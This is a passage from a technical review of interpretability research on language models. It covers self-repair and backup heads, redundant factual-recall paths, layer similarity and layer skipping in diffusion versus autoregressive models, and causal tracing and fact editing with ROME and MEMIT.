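The pattern also appears on ordinary text, as well as factual prompts, and when single heads are removed instead of whole layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024) showed this in several model families in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3. They found such repair in many later layers. It was usually partial, but it varied widely from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution.

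Perhaps 30% of the repair came from rescaling rather than from a backup component. The model rescales the residual stream to a standard size before the output step. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling amplifies everything that remains, including other contributions to the right answer. Ablation therefore understates the head's importance, but this doesn't mean that another component can do the head's job.

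Recent work asks how much of the rest involves backups. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that components don't switch on when others fail. They studied how four autoregressive models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. Instead of deleting an important neuron's signal, they varied its strength $\lambda$ from 1 (normal) through 0 (neutral) to −1 (the value from a matching statement with the opposite answer). The contribution of a later unit $r$ was close to a straight line:

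$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

For example, a unit with an own value of 1 and a slope $\gamma_r$ of −1.5 contributes −0.5 in the intact model, so it works against the right answer. When the earlier signal is neutral, the unit contributes +1 and appears to compensate, although its response to the signal has not changed. Ahmad and colleagues call such a unit a counterweight. Of the 81 units they tested, 52 were counterweights and another 16 had a reliably positive slope. In the GPT-2 circuit for names, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

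Gong and colleagues also found a graded response, with the backups contributing more as each name mover was removed. They describe the backups as dormant, but their results fit the straight line better than a sudden switch. The two papers disagree about what the backups do in the intact model, but a head with a negative slope can still supply the answer after damage, so it counts as a component that could do the task.

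Some of this counteraction occurs without any ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream on ordinary text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, each layer partly reverses what the previous one added, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 between successive additions. The correction also scales with the strength of the previous layer's output, so weakening a layer weakens the correction to it. Since later layers may cancel part of a component's output, the component may affect the answer less than a sharp logit lens reading suggests.

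GPT-2 was one of the two families without this pattern. The circuit that made autoregressive models look so orderly was found in GPT-2, but the models that today's converted models were made from do have the pattern.

Repair also changes with model size. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) ran the names task on six Pythia models and removed enough of the heads that retrieve the name to reduce the margin by 0.5. The 410-million-parameter model recovered 0.55, slightly more than it had lost, while the 12-billion-parameter model recovered only about 0.12. Most of the smaller model's repair came from heads that normally suppress the answer but did so less after the removal, as the counterweight account predicts.

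The remaining repair spread over more heads as the models grew. One head accounted for 90% of the positive response from backup heads in the 1-billion-parameter model, but it took 34 heads in the largest. When Gupta and colleagues prevented these 34 heads from responding, the loss grew by about 0.30. Larger autoregressive models therefore seem to have more distributed backups but less effective repair overall, possibly because the responses of different heads partly cancel. We can't assume that a 7-billion-parameter model can lose its name movers as easily as GPT-2 small.

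### More than one route to a fact

The strongest evidence for redundancy in current autoregressive models concerns how they recall facts. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) looks for the layers that a name must pass through before the model can answer a question about it. The paper tests LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, each on 2,000 facts that the model recalled correctly.

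One of their prompts is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model completes with "German". The researchers first find the layer by which the model has finished processing the name. They take the vectors at "Angela Merkel" after a given layer and copy them into every higher layer at the same positions, which they call locking. The rest of the prompt can still attend to the name, but the higher layers can't process the name any further. If the model still answers "German", the vectors already contained the information needed for the answer. For Merkel, this first happens at layer 9.

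The second step is to find out which layers up to that point are necessary. The researchers use a counterfactual prompt, "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", whose answer is "English". They feed Merkel's initial embedding directly into a higher layer and fill the skipped layers with the vectors from the Gates prompt. If the model still answers "German", the skipped layers were not needed, because any information they passed on was about Gates.

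The search is greedy, always taking the longest jump that works. A jump from the embedding to layer 5 fails because the model answers "English", but a jump to layer 4 succeeds. From the output of layer 4, the longest successful jump is to layer 8. The search continues until locking the latest output is enough to produce "German". Hochman and colleagues call the resulting path of layers minimal because no layer can be removed from it without losing the answer, though a shorter path may exist.

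They then repeated the search without the upper limit, so that a path could end at any depth. For Merkel this gave a second path, longer and deeper than the first. Most other facts had one too:

| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| First path: average final layer | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| First path: average length, counting the embedding | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| First paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
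| Facts with a different second path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Second path: average final layer | 13.9 | 18.1 |
| Second path: average length, counting the embedding | 9.5 | 10.5 |

The first paths show that recall takes several layers, but "non-contiguous" describes Qwen3 better than LLaMA. For most facts, LLaMA uses an unbroken run of early layers. Two thirds of its first paths skip no layers, and the average path skips only 0.7.

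The second paths are more surprising because they show that much later layers can extract the right fact from a name that has had little processing. In about a third of cases, joining the start of the first path to the end of the second also gave the right answer. The true number of routes is probably higher, because the search tried only two upper limits and never undid a jump. Hochman and colleagues suggest that this spread may help explain why the best layer for editing a fact is often not the one where tracing locates it.

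However, a path counts as a second one if it differs from the first at all, so the two can share layers. The second path's depth also depends on which vectors fill the skipped layers. When the researchers used Merkel's latest vectors instead of those for Gates, LLaMA's second paths ended at layer 17.7 on average, almost four layers later, though their average length barely changed. The evidence that a second path exists is therefore stronger than the evidence for where it is.

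These results also concern whole layers. Each step on a path includes all of a layer's attention heads and its MLP, so a five-layer path could depend on five neurons or on thousands. The study is good evidence that factual recall is distributed across layers and has redundant routes, but it doesn't test whether the work within a layer is specialised.

### Sharp by one method, diffuse by another

Redundancy is one reason methods can disagree about how concentrated a model's computation is. Suppose ten attention heads all supply the same signal, and any one of them is enough for the right answer.

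| Method | Result | Impression |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one head at a time | No loss for any of them | No head matters |
| Find the smallest circuit that does the task | One head | Extremely sharp |
| Restore one head at a time in a corrupted run | Full recovery for each | Ten capable heads |
| EAP-IG with enough steps | A tenth of the score for each | Diffuse |
| Remove all ten | Complete failure | The group is essential |

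If nine of the ten are inactive on both the clean and the corrupted prompt, EAP-IG scores them zero, and the model looks sharp by that method too. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves that when either of two connections is enough, the smallest circuit that fully reproduces the model's behaviour needs only one. A search for small, accurate circuits therefore favours sharp-looking answers, whether or not the model's computation is sharp.

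Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, observed a similar conflict in small four-layer transformers trained to sort numbers. Some heads in the early layers had large gradients, but removing one of them lowered accuracy by only 3.1 percentage points on average. Each network had about 3.5 such heads, so their separate effects would add up to about 11 points, but removing them together lowered accuracy by 43.8 points. These heads would seem unimportant if ablated one at a time, yet they had larger gradients than late-layer heads that mattered more individually. Ye measured gradients of the weights, which is cruder than EAP-IG, so the size of the mismatch may not carry over to circuit maps.

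An autoregressive model can look general-purpose when researchers study heads and MLPs but specialised when they study neurons, so the unit of analysis matters as much as the method. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared the circuits that the same model uses for different tasks. With EAP-IG, the circuits for any two tasks in the Gemma-2 models shared most of their heads and MLPs, with overlaps from 0.62 to 1.00. The circuits for Boolean logic and the names task were identical. At the level of single neurons, circuits in all the models overlapped by at most 0.19, except for two closely related sets of exam questions.

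### The dominant path

A model can have several routes to an answer and still use one of them nearly all the time. The locking test shows that LLaMA has usually finished processing a name by layer 5, so it doesn't need the deeper path in a normal run. Hochman and colleagues leave open whether the model ever uses these deeper paths without intervention, and say the paths may be leftovers from training. If so, the model's computation in normal runs is fairly concentrated, even though it has redundant paths available.

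Ahmad and colleagues also found strong concentration in the same four models that had so many counterweights. In each, replacing the signal in one or two neurons with its value on the opposite statement removed 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the right verdict. One of the four was an instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, Dream's parent. The swap reverses the neurons' signal rather than just removing it. If the effect is linear, removal alone would reduce the preference by about half as much, or around 27%, which is still a large share for one or two neurons out of hundreds of thousands.

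Even if autoregressive models are distributed too, that would not explain why diffusion models are more so. Kong and colleagues applied the same measures to each converted model and its autoregressive parent, and found weaker specialists after conversion. Goel and colleagues found that the diffusion model LLaDA can skip some of its layers and keep over 90% of its performance on maths and coding, while autoregressive models collapse when they skip as many.

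Backup heads suggest one possible answer. A parent model may have a few active heads for a task and many others that could do it but contribute little. If conversion makes these others active in normal runs, EAP-IG will show the task spreading over more heads, even though no more heads can do it than before. Researchers could test this by removing Qwen's leading heads for the names task, using Gong and colleagues' method to find the backups, and checking whether Dream relies on those same heads when nothing has been removed.

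## Whether diffusion models do their work in earlier or later layers

Two sets of measurements seem to disagree about whether diffusion training moves computation to earlier layers. Kong and colleagues' attribution scores place much of Dream's work on global tasks in the early layers, much earlier than in its parent, Qwen. Goel and colleagues measured how much each layer changes the residual stream, and found that Dream changes it at almost the same depths as Qwen. LLaDA, which was trained from scratch, changes it very little in the early layers and most near the end, so it looks like an exception if diffusion training does move computation earlier.

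### How much each layer changes the stream

Goel and colleagues used cosine similarity to measure how much each layer changes the vector. A score close to 1 means the layer barely turns it. In LLaDA, the similarity stays above 0.95 almost throughout layers 1 to 13 and hardly varies from one denoising step to the next. From layer 14 it becomes more uneven, and it is lowest in layers 24 to 31. Qwen and Dream both show bands of lower similarity from around layers 2 to 6 onwards, in nearly the same places, and neither has LLaDA's early plateau.

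Comparing the vectors at neighbouring tokens within the same layer also separates LLaDA from Qwen and Dream. In the first half of LLaDA, these vectors have a similarity above 0.9, and they diverge only in later layers. In Qwen and Dream, they differ considerably at every depth. Goel and colleagues conclude that LLaDA first forms a representation of the whole sequence and refines it later, while Qwen and Dream work token by token in every layer.

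*Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* compares every pair of layers, and the results support the basic pattern. LLaDA's early layers look nearly identical, even 15 layers apart. In Llama-3.1-8B, an autoregressive model of almost the same design, the early layers are distinct and the later ones more alike. The layer-similarity maps for Dream and Qwen are again hard to tell apart.

### Skipping layers

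If LLaDA's early layers change so little, the model might work without some of them. Goel and colleagues tested this by skipping the layers with the highest similarity, but never two in a row. They chose the layers for each model in advance and skipped the same ones on every task. The table shows the percentage of its normal score that each model kept, averaged over two maths benchmarks (GSM8K and MATH-500) and two programming benchmarks (HumanEval and MBPP).

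| Layers skipped | LLaDA-Instruct (32 layers) | Dream-Base (28) | Dream-Instruct (28) | Qwen-Instruct (28) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 102 | 78 | 85 | 85 |
| 3 | 97 | 72 | 66 | 70 |
| 4 | 93 | 65 | 29 | 43 |
| 5 | 93 | 40 | 6 | 16 |
| 6 | 92 | 17 | 4 | 5 |

With six layers removed, LLaDA keeps about 92% of its performance, while Qwen keeps only 3% to 6%, depending on the task. Qwen already drops to 43% with four layers removed.

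Comparing the instruction-tuned versions of Dream and Qwen gives no sign that conversion to diffusion made Dream more tolerant of skipped layers. With four layers skipped, Dream-Instruct does worse than Qwen on all four tasks, keeping 18% against 42% on GSM8K and 29% against 45% on HumanEval. Goel and colleagues suggest that diffusion training has partly restructured Dream-Base, because it declines more gently than Qwen. But the versions of Qwen and LLaDA in this test were instruction-tuned, so Dream-Instruct is a fairer comparison than Dream-Base.

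The Dream-Base figures are also erratic. On MBPP, the model keeps 48% of its score with two layers skipped but 91% with three. This is odd because the algorithm adds new layers to those already skipped, so the three include the original two.

How well LLaDA tolerates skipped layers depends heavily on which layers are skipped. When Goel and colleagues dropped the rule against skipping adjacent layers and skipped eight, LLaDA kept 40% of its GSM8K score instead of 94%, and 8% of its HumanEval score instead of 60%. Skipping six layers chosen at random left it with 77% and 36%. The plateau from layer 1 to layer 13 contains at most seven layers that aren't adjacent to each other, so an eighth has to come from later in the model. That may be why LLaDA's average drops from 89% with seven layers skipped to 74% with eight.

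Some of LLaDA's tolerance for skipped layers may also come from recomputing vectors at each pass. When Goel and colleagues combined skipping with a more extensive cache, which reuses vectors from earlier passes, LLaDA kept only 68% of its GSM8K score with six layers skipped.

Qwen is also an awkward comparison for LLaDA because LLaDA's design is much closer to Llama's. According to *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression* (2026), similarity between layers is spread more widely across the depth of Qwen models than of Llama, OLMo and Mistral models. Some of the gap between Qwen and LLaDA could therefore come from differences between model families.

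*Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* avoids this problem with a pruning experiment that compares LLaDA with Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers removed half the weights from each model, taking somewhat more from either the early layers or the late ones. LLaDA did 8.4% better when the early layers lost more, and Llama did 8.4% worse. This is stronger evidence than the contrast with Qwen that LLaDA can spare more of its early layers.

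### The mark of the starting weights

Goel and colleagues think Dream resembles Qwen because a model's starting weights still affect it after conversion. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* suggests the effect lasts because the weights stay close to their original values during conversion.

Zhou and colleagues suspect that the starting weights also affect when features for topic, sentiment and style emerge as Dream denoises text. In Dream, all three emerged in the last quarter of denoising, at every layer they examined. In the deepest layer they examined in LLaDA, about 72% of the change in sentiment came in the first eighth of denoising. Zhou and colleagues think Dream's delay probably carries over from autoregressive training, but they did not test this, and the two models differ in many other ways.

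Other measurements group Dream with LLaDA instead. Dai and colleagues gave models a question and ten documents, one of which held the answer, and traced the flow of attention through all the layers. The flow stayed on the first token in Qwen and Llama wherever the answer was, but in Dream and LLaDA it moved with the document that held the answer. Dream does fall between the two groups in how much it gains from retrieved passages, which raised its average score on question-answering tests by 13 points, compared with 10 for Qwen, 7 for Llama and 26 for LLaDA.

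Dream also resembles LLaDA in *DLM-Scope*, where Wang and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on diffusion models. They replaced the residual stream at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which keeps only a limited number of features. This usually raises a model's loss because the reconstruction omits some information. In the early layers of Dream and LLaDA, however, the loss fell when the reconstruction used few features. This effect was absent or much weaker in Qwen.

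With more features, the change in LLaDA's loss shrank towards zero, so the improvement seems to come from what the reconstruction omits. The early layers of a diffusion model may therefore carry material that hinders prediction. That would fit with redundancy in LLaDA's early layers, but Dream shows the same effect without the plateau. The loss is also averaged over masked tokens in ordinary text, so it doesn't show which layers solve a particular task.

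Dream thus seems to retain some features of its starting weights but not others. Its layers turn the residual stream by about as much as Qwen's do, but its heads read from different places. These findings are compatible because a head can add an update of the same size with different content.

*DLM-Scope* also gives a reason to be cautious in interpreting layer-skipping results. Autoencoders trained on Dream-Base worked almost as well in Dream-Instruct as ones trained on Dream-Instruct itself, at every layer tested except the last, so the two models must represent text in much the same way through most of their depth. Yet with four layers skipped, one keeps 65% of its performance and the other 29%, so models with similar representations can evidently differ greatly in how much performance they lose when layers are skipped.

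### From structure to content

Dai and colleagues also looked at what diffusion models attend to at each depth. They split the match between a head's query and a key into length and direction:

$$q \cdot k = \lVert q \rVert\, \lVert k \rVert \cos\theta$$

In the early layers of LLaDA and Dream, attention scores are fairly even across positions. In the middle layers, a few anchor positions score higher because their keys align better with the queries and the product of the query and key vectors' lengths is larger. Nearly all the anchors are structural tokens, with newlines making up 61% and end-of-text markers 29%. After about layer 20, the product of lengths lowers the anchors' scores relative to other positions, and words that carry meaning receive a larger share of the attention.

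Dai and colleagues scored each head by how often the relevant words in the context were among the tokens it attended to most while the model wrote its answer. The high-scoring retrieval heads lie mostly in the middle and deep layers, which suggests that diffusion models do much of their work with content in fairly late layers. But the researchers mapped these heads only in diffusion models, so the result doesn't show whether autoregressive models do this work earlier or later.

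This finding also doesn't contradict Kong and colleagues' account. When the documents come before the answer, the task is close to prefix-dominant, and Kong and colleagues also find that Dream does its work in the later layers on the names task. The retrieval heads would be a problem for their account only if the same heads dominated a global task such as Countdown.

Evidence from LLaDA-V, a multimodal relative of LLaDA, suggests that the early layers also contribute. *Efficient Token Pruning for LLaDA-V* (2026) reports that discarding half the image tokens at layer 3 did more harm than discarding them at layer 15. The layers in between must therefore still be taking information from the image. Nobody has reported whether LLaDA-V shares LLaDA's plateau, but if it does, those layers gather useful information while barely changing the direction of the residual stream.

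### Why high similarity can mislead

A single large number in the residual stream can hide changes in all the others. Suppose one channel has the constant value $c$, and the rest of the vector has length $r$ both before and after a layer. If the rest has a similarity of $\rho$ across the layer, the similarity of the whole vector is

$$\frac{c^2 + r^2\rho}{c^2 + r^2}$$

If $c$ is three times $r$ and the rest turns by 60 degrees, so that $\rho$ is 0.5, the whole vector still scores 0.95.

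In LLaDA, one channel is up to five times as large as the next largest and persists through the first half of the network. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* calls it a super-outlier. Excluding it from the calculation removed much of the similarity between layers, though LLaDA's layers remained more alike than Llama's. Goel and colleagues did not exclude it, so part of the plateau they found in layer similarity comes from this channel. The channel is large at every token position, which also makes neighbouring tokens look alike, so it may explain some of the evidence for a shared representation of the whole sequence.

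LLaDA's weights suggest that its early layers are well trained. Under one theory of neural-network training, well-trained layers have weight matrices dominated by a few strong directions. LLaDA's early layers show this pattern more strongly than its later ones, while Llama's layers are more even. High similarity usually points to late layers that have learned little in autoregressive models, but in LLaDA it may come from early layers that have learned a few things very strongly. The theory is an indirect way to judge a layer, but similarity can't distinguish between these two cases.

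### Dispensable alone, needed together

A model can also do without a layer only because the neighbouring layers are still there. Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, removed runs of consecutive layers from LLaDA, which the main skipping rule never does. They used ten GSM8K problems, and the intact model solved seven of them.

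| Layers removed, counting from 1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| Any one (average) | 60.9% |
| Two in a row (average) | 48.8% |
| Four in a row (average) | 28.8% |
| Eight in a row | Collapse |
| 1 to 4 | 0% |
| 15 to 18 | 30% |
| 29 to 32 | 10% |

The gap of 20 percentage points between the middle and late runs is a difference of two problems out of ten. The averages are more reliable because they cover many different removals. Accuracy falls steadily as the run of removed layers grows, which suggests that many layers each perform part of the computation, not that LLaDA has spare copies of it.

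The first layer probably explains much of the apparent conflict between the total failure without layers 1 to 4 and the results of Goel and colleagues, whose skipped layers lie mostly in the first 40–60% of LLaDA. Zhong and colleagues found that the first layer changes the stream far more than the layers that follow, and that removing its attention alone does disproportionate damage. Tokens first exchange information in this layer. An algorithm that picks the most similar layers is unlikely to pick it, so the skipping test provides little evidence about it.

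The first layer also stands out in Dream, where Kong and colleagues call it layer 0 because they count from 0. Of the 14 early connections among Dream's top thirty on Countdown, 13 run from the input to layer 0's heads or from those heads to its MLP, and the other runs from layer 0 to layer 1. Some of the apparent conflict therefore comes from treating the first dozen layers as a single region. Dream may do important work in the first layer while LLaDA can do without several of the next twelve.

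But the first layer can't be the whole explanation. Kong and colleagues' ablation greatly reduced performance on Countdown without touching that layer. It removed the top-ranked components from layers 2 to 8 together, so it is closer to Zhong and colleagues' runs of layers than to Goel and colleagues' scattered ones.

Zhong and colleagues also applied the logit lens to each layer of LLaDA. The resulting predictions were mostly unreadable in the early layers and became accurate only in the late ones. The early layers may still contribute by assembling information that only later layers turn into words.

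### Different quantities, tasks and models

Attribution and similarity would differ even if researchers measured both perfectly, because attribution depends only on what differs between two prompts. For Countdown, Kong and colleagues make the corrupted prompt by raising the target by one and shuffling the numbers. Dream could therefore have inherited most of its layer profile from Qwen and still have learned a new route through the early layers for the target and the numbers. That route might be decisive for Countdown but too small to show in a similarity measure that averages over whole vectors.

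The tasks also differ. Goel and colleagues tested maths and programming problems, but not Countdown, Sudoku or filling in a missing phrase, where the case for reorganisation is strongest. The choice of test also affects how damaging the removal of layers appears. In *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026), removing seven layers from a language model with the least damaging method lowered its average on six multiple-choice tests from 75.9% to 62.5%. Guessing would score about 38%, so the model kept well over half of its advantage over chance. Qwen lost nearly all of its performance when six layers were removed, but it had to write out whole solutions, where one mistake can spoil the answer. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* also found that which layers seem redundant depends on the text and the criterion used to choose them.

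Dream is also the only diffusion model with both kinds of measurement, and its two results are compatible. Kong and colleagues have no attribution scores for LLaDA, which is the only model that shows the plateau. The results seem to conflict when we generalise Dream's early attribution and LLaDA's early plateau to all diffusion models. Even in LLaDA, a small change of direction doesn't rule out important computation, since the model seems to recall facts in an early block of layers.

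The shift towards earlier layers may also be smaller than it looks on one task, Semantic Infilling. Kong and colleagues report a centre of gravity of 3.8 for Dream with three denoising steps, against 13.7 for Qwen, but Dream's figure was 10.6 with two steps and 10.7 with four. Dream's figure is lower than Qwen's each time, but the gap is about ten layers with three steps and about three layers with two or four. Kong and colleagues found that the Greater-Than result was stable when they varied the number of steps, and they did not report this check for Countdown.

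### An experiment that would decide

The most informative experiment would apply both measures to the same prompts in Qwen, Dream and LLaDA. Researchers could use Countdown and the names task, keeping only the problems that all three models solve. For each layer, they would record the attribution and the change in direction, calculating the change in direction without LLaDA's outlier channel.

They would then test the early layers directly, using the same block in every model, such as the second layer through to the end of the first third. They would keep the block running but replace what it adds to the residual stream with what it adds on the corrupted prompt. This would remove only the information that the task depends on, whereas skipping the block would also remove the outlier and everything else the layers supply. A separate run would do the same for the first layer.

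If diffusion training moves global tasks into the early layers, this intervention should hurt Dream and LLaDA much more than Qwen on Countdown, but not on the names task. If the starting weights determine where the computation happens, the intervention should hurt Dream about as much as Qwen on both tasks, and only LLaDA should differ. If it hurts Dream and Qwen equally on Countdown even though their attribution scores differ, the early shift would reflect how attribution behaves in a diffusion model more than where the model does its computation.

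## Whether factual recall moves or only spreads out

Factual recall is a good test of whether diffusion training moves a computation or spreads it out, because researchers have traced it in both kinds of model with the same method. Both seem to look up a fact in the early-to-middle layers, at the position of the subject (such as "The Eiffel Tower"). In diffusion models, the effect there is weaker, and the lookup draws on different information. Kong and colleagues' hypothesis predicts that recall should stay in place, because the text to the left of the answer is enough to work it out, so the result is compatible with their claim that global tasks move to earlier layers.

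### The recall site in autoregressive models

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, an autoregressive model with 48 layers. One prompt was "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle". The intact model gave the right answer an average probability of 27.0%, and adding noise to the subject cut this to 8.5%. Restoring a single vector, the residual stream at the subject's last token after layer 15, recovered 8.7 percentage points, almost half of the drop.

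Meng and colleagues then restored the outputs of the MLPs and the attention blocks separately. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more in later layers, at the last token of the prompt. They proposed that middle-layer MLPs take in a vector that identifies the subject and add facts about it, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt.

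The figure of 6.6 points comes from restoring ten neighbouring MLPs together. Restoring only one generally had a negligible effect, so no single MLP did the lookup alone, even in the model where researchers first found this site.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, worked out the order of the steps of factual recall in GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. In prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", they stopped the last position from attending to either the subject ("Beats Music") or the relation ("is owned by") in a few neighbouring layers. Blocking the relation lowered the probability of the right answer by 35% to 45%, and blocking the subject lowered it by up to 60%. The relation mattered in earlier layers than the subject did.

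Geva and colleagues concluded that recall has three steps. Early MLPs first add many of the subject's attributes to its vector. Information about the relation then moves to the last position. Finally, attention heads use that information to extract the matching attribute from the subject's vector. After the first step, the logit lens decodes the vector for "Iron Man" into words such as "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark".

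The causal mask helps explain this order. The vectors at "Beats Music" can't contain information about "is owned by", so the early MLPs there have to process the subject without access to the relation. This restriction depends on word order. In "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the relation comes first, so the vectors at "Angela Merkel" can include information about it.

### Tracing a fact and editing it

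Researchers have often tested a traced location by changing the weights there. The method that Meng and colleagues developed for this, ROME, treats one weight matrix $W$ in an MLP as a memory that turns a key $k$ into a value $Wk$. The key $k_*$ for a fact is the MLP's internal activation at the last subject token. Gradient descent finds a value $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer, and ROME then changes $W$ so that it maps $k_*$ to $v_*$:

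$$W' = W + (v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

The matrix $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and including it limits the damage to other facts. For a query with some other key $k$, the edit adds $\alpha(k)\,(v_* - Wk_*)$ to the MLP's output, where

$$\alpha(k) = \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

The factor $\alpha$ is 1 for the original key and close to 0 for an unrelated one. A reworded question therefore activates the edit only if it produces a similar key.

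Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that tracing doesn't predict where an edit will succeed, so ROME's success is weaker evidence for the trace than it seemed. For 652 facts in GPT-J, they compared the tracing effect at several layers with the success of an edit at the same layer. At layer 6, which ROME uses by default, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

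Edits worked almost everywhere, with an average score above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. This fits the redundant recall paths that Hochman and colleagues later found. A successful edit shows that changing a layer can control the answer, but not that the model normally recalls the fact there.

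### The same site, with a weaker effect

Park and Jo compared the instruction-tuned versions of two main pairs of models, LLaMA-3-8B with LLaDA and Qwen2.5-7B with Dream. The two models in each pair have the same number of layers. The researchers started with 1,209 facts and kept those that each model answered correctly.

All four models had an early site at the last subject token, mainly in early-to-middle MLPs, and a late site at the answer position, mainly in attention. Meng and colleagues associate the early site with recall. Three more pairs, including DiffuLLaMA and DiffuGPT with their parent models, also showed an early MLP effect within the subject. Of these six models, only DiffuGPT had the effect peak at the first subject token instead of the last.

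The early effect was weaker in LLaDA and Dream than in their autoregressive counterparts. Differences in confidence might have explained this, because tracing effects are usually stronger for facts that a model predicts with more confidence. So Park and Jo grouped the facts by the probability that the intact model assigned to the right answer. The table shows the peak share of the lost probability that restoration at the early site recovered, for five of their nine groups.

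| Probability in the intact model | LLaMA-3 | LLaDA | Qwen | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–0.2 | 71% | 21% | 84% | 34% |
| 0.3–0.4 | 71% | 16% | 76% | 34% |
| 0.5–0.6 | 76% | 19% | 66% | 41% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 68% | 20% | 74% | 46% |
| 0.9–1.0 | 86% | 49% | 93% | 67% |

The diffusion model has the lower peak in all nine groups. LLaDA's peak is 18% to 57% as high as LLaMA-3's, and Dream's is 41% to 72% as high as Qwen's. The gap is narrowest for the facts the models are most confident about. Some groups are small, with as few as 32 facts, and the two models in a pair may contribute different facts to the same group. Even so, differences in confidence can't plausibly explain a gap this large and consistent.

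Park and Jo conclude that recall in diffusion models is spread across more layers and positions. They may be right, but a lower peak doesn't show this, because the peak would also be lower if restoration recovered less at every layer and the profile were no wider. A direct test would restore larger and larger sets of layers and subject tokens and check whether a diffusion model needs a larger set to recover the same share.

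The evidence for a shared location is better, although ten-layer windows cover about a third of each network and could hide a small shift. The best layers for editing don't suggest a consistent shift either. Park and Jo found that edits worked best in layers 4 to 7 of both diffusion models, which is later than in LLaDA's counterpart, LLaMA-3 (layers 1 to 4), but earlier than in Dream's counterpart, Qwen (layers 7 to 10).

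Tracing and editing results also diverge in Dream. The rank correlation across layers between the tracing effect and the success of edits is only 0.33 in Dream, compared with 0.98 in LLaDA, because edits in Dream keep working in layers where the tracing effect has already declined.

### Why edits to longer answers fail

The two kinds of model share an editing site, but edits to longer answers often fail in diffusion models. Park and Jo used MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads each edit over several layers. They tested 200 facts at each answer length and also tried a correction for the diffusion models. The table shows the percentage of edits that made the model produce the full new answer.

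| Tokens in the new answer | LLaMA-3 | LLaDA | LLaDA, corrected | Qwen | Dream | Dream, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 92 | – | 100 | 97 | – |
| 2 | 95 | 60 | 87 | 99 | 88 | 99 |
| 3 | 92 | 33 | 76 | 97 | 47 | 90 |
| 4 | 89 | 27 | 73 | 95 | 34 | 80 |

Suppose the edit changes Lionel Messi's team to "Inter Miami". In an autoregressive model, MEMIT fits the edit so that "Inter" follows the prompt and "Miami" follows "Inter", which is also how the model generates the answer. In a diffusion model, the basic version of MEMIT fits both words with both positions masked. If the model then fills in "Inter" first, it has to predict "Miami" from a partly filled answer that MEMIT never used when fitting the edit.

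Park and Jo tested this on LLaDA, using edits after which the model predicted every token correctly when the whole answer was masked. Revealing the correct first token caused the model to get at least one of the remaining tokens wrong in 33% of two-token answers and 53% of four-token answers. Failed answers often kept part of the target, as when the model wrote "dance" instead of "trance".

Their correction also fits the edit on partly filled answers. At each optimisation step after the first, it reveals a random number of the correct tokens in random positions and adjusts the edit to predict the rest. Varying the revealed tokens seems to matter more than the extra optimisation steps. With the same number of steps but only fully masked answers, 39% of LLaDA's four-token edits succeeded, compared with 73% under the correction.

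However, partly filled answers can't be the whole explanation. Park and Jo also had LLaDA fill all the positions in one pass, so that no partly filled answer occurred. Only 31% of four-token edits succeeded, barely more than the 27% when the model filled one position at a time. So most of these edits must have failed even in the fully masked state, which MEMIT had fitted them to. The correction raised the one-pass figure to 72%, so it must also strengthen edits in that state. This may be because a value that works in many states survives better when MEMIT writes a batch of edits into the same weights, but nobody has tested this.

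### What the lookup reads

Guo and colleagues examined what information the early MLPs receive when a diffusion model recalls a fact. They propose that one such model, LLaDA, recalls facts in two steps. Attention in layer 0, the first layer, brings the wording of the relation into the subject's position. The MLPs in layers 1 to 8 then use the combined vector to look up the fact. These MLPs can therefore access both the subject and the relation even when the relation comes after the subject, unlike the early MLPs of an autoregressive model.

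To trace recall in LLaDA, Guo and colleagues masked the subject and then restored internal states at its positions. Restoring the layer-0 attention output recovered 0.238 of the lost probability. They then let the subject tokens attend to only one kind of token in that layer:

| What the subject tokens could attend to in layer 0 | Share recovered |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.238 |
| The relation only | 0.199 |
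| Other tokens of the subject only | 0.049 |
| Themselves only | 0.008 |
| The masked answer only | −0.008 |

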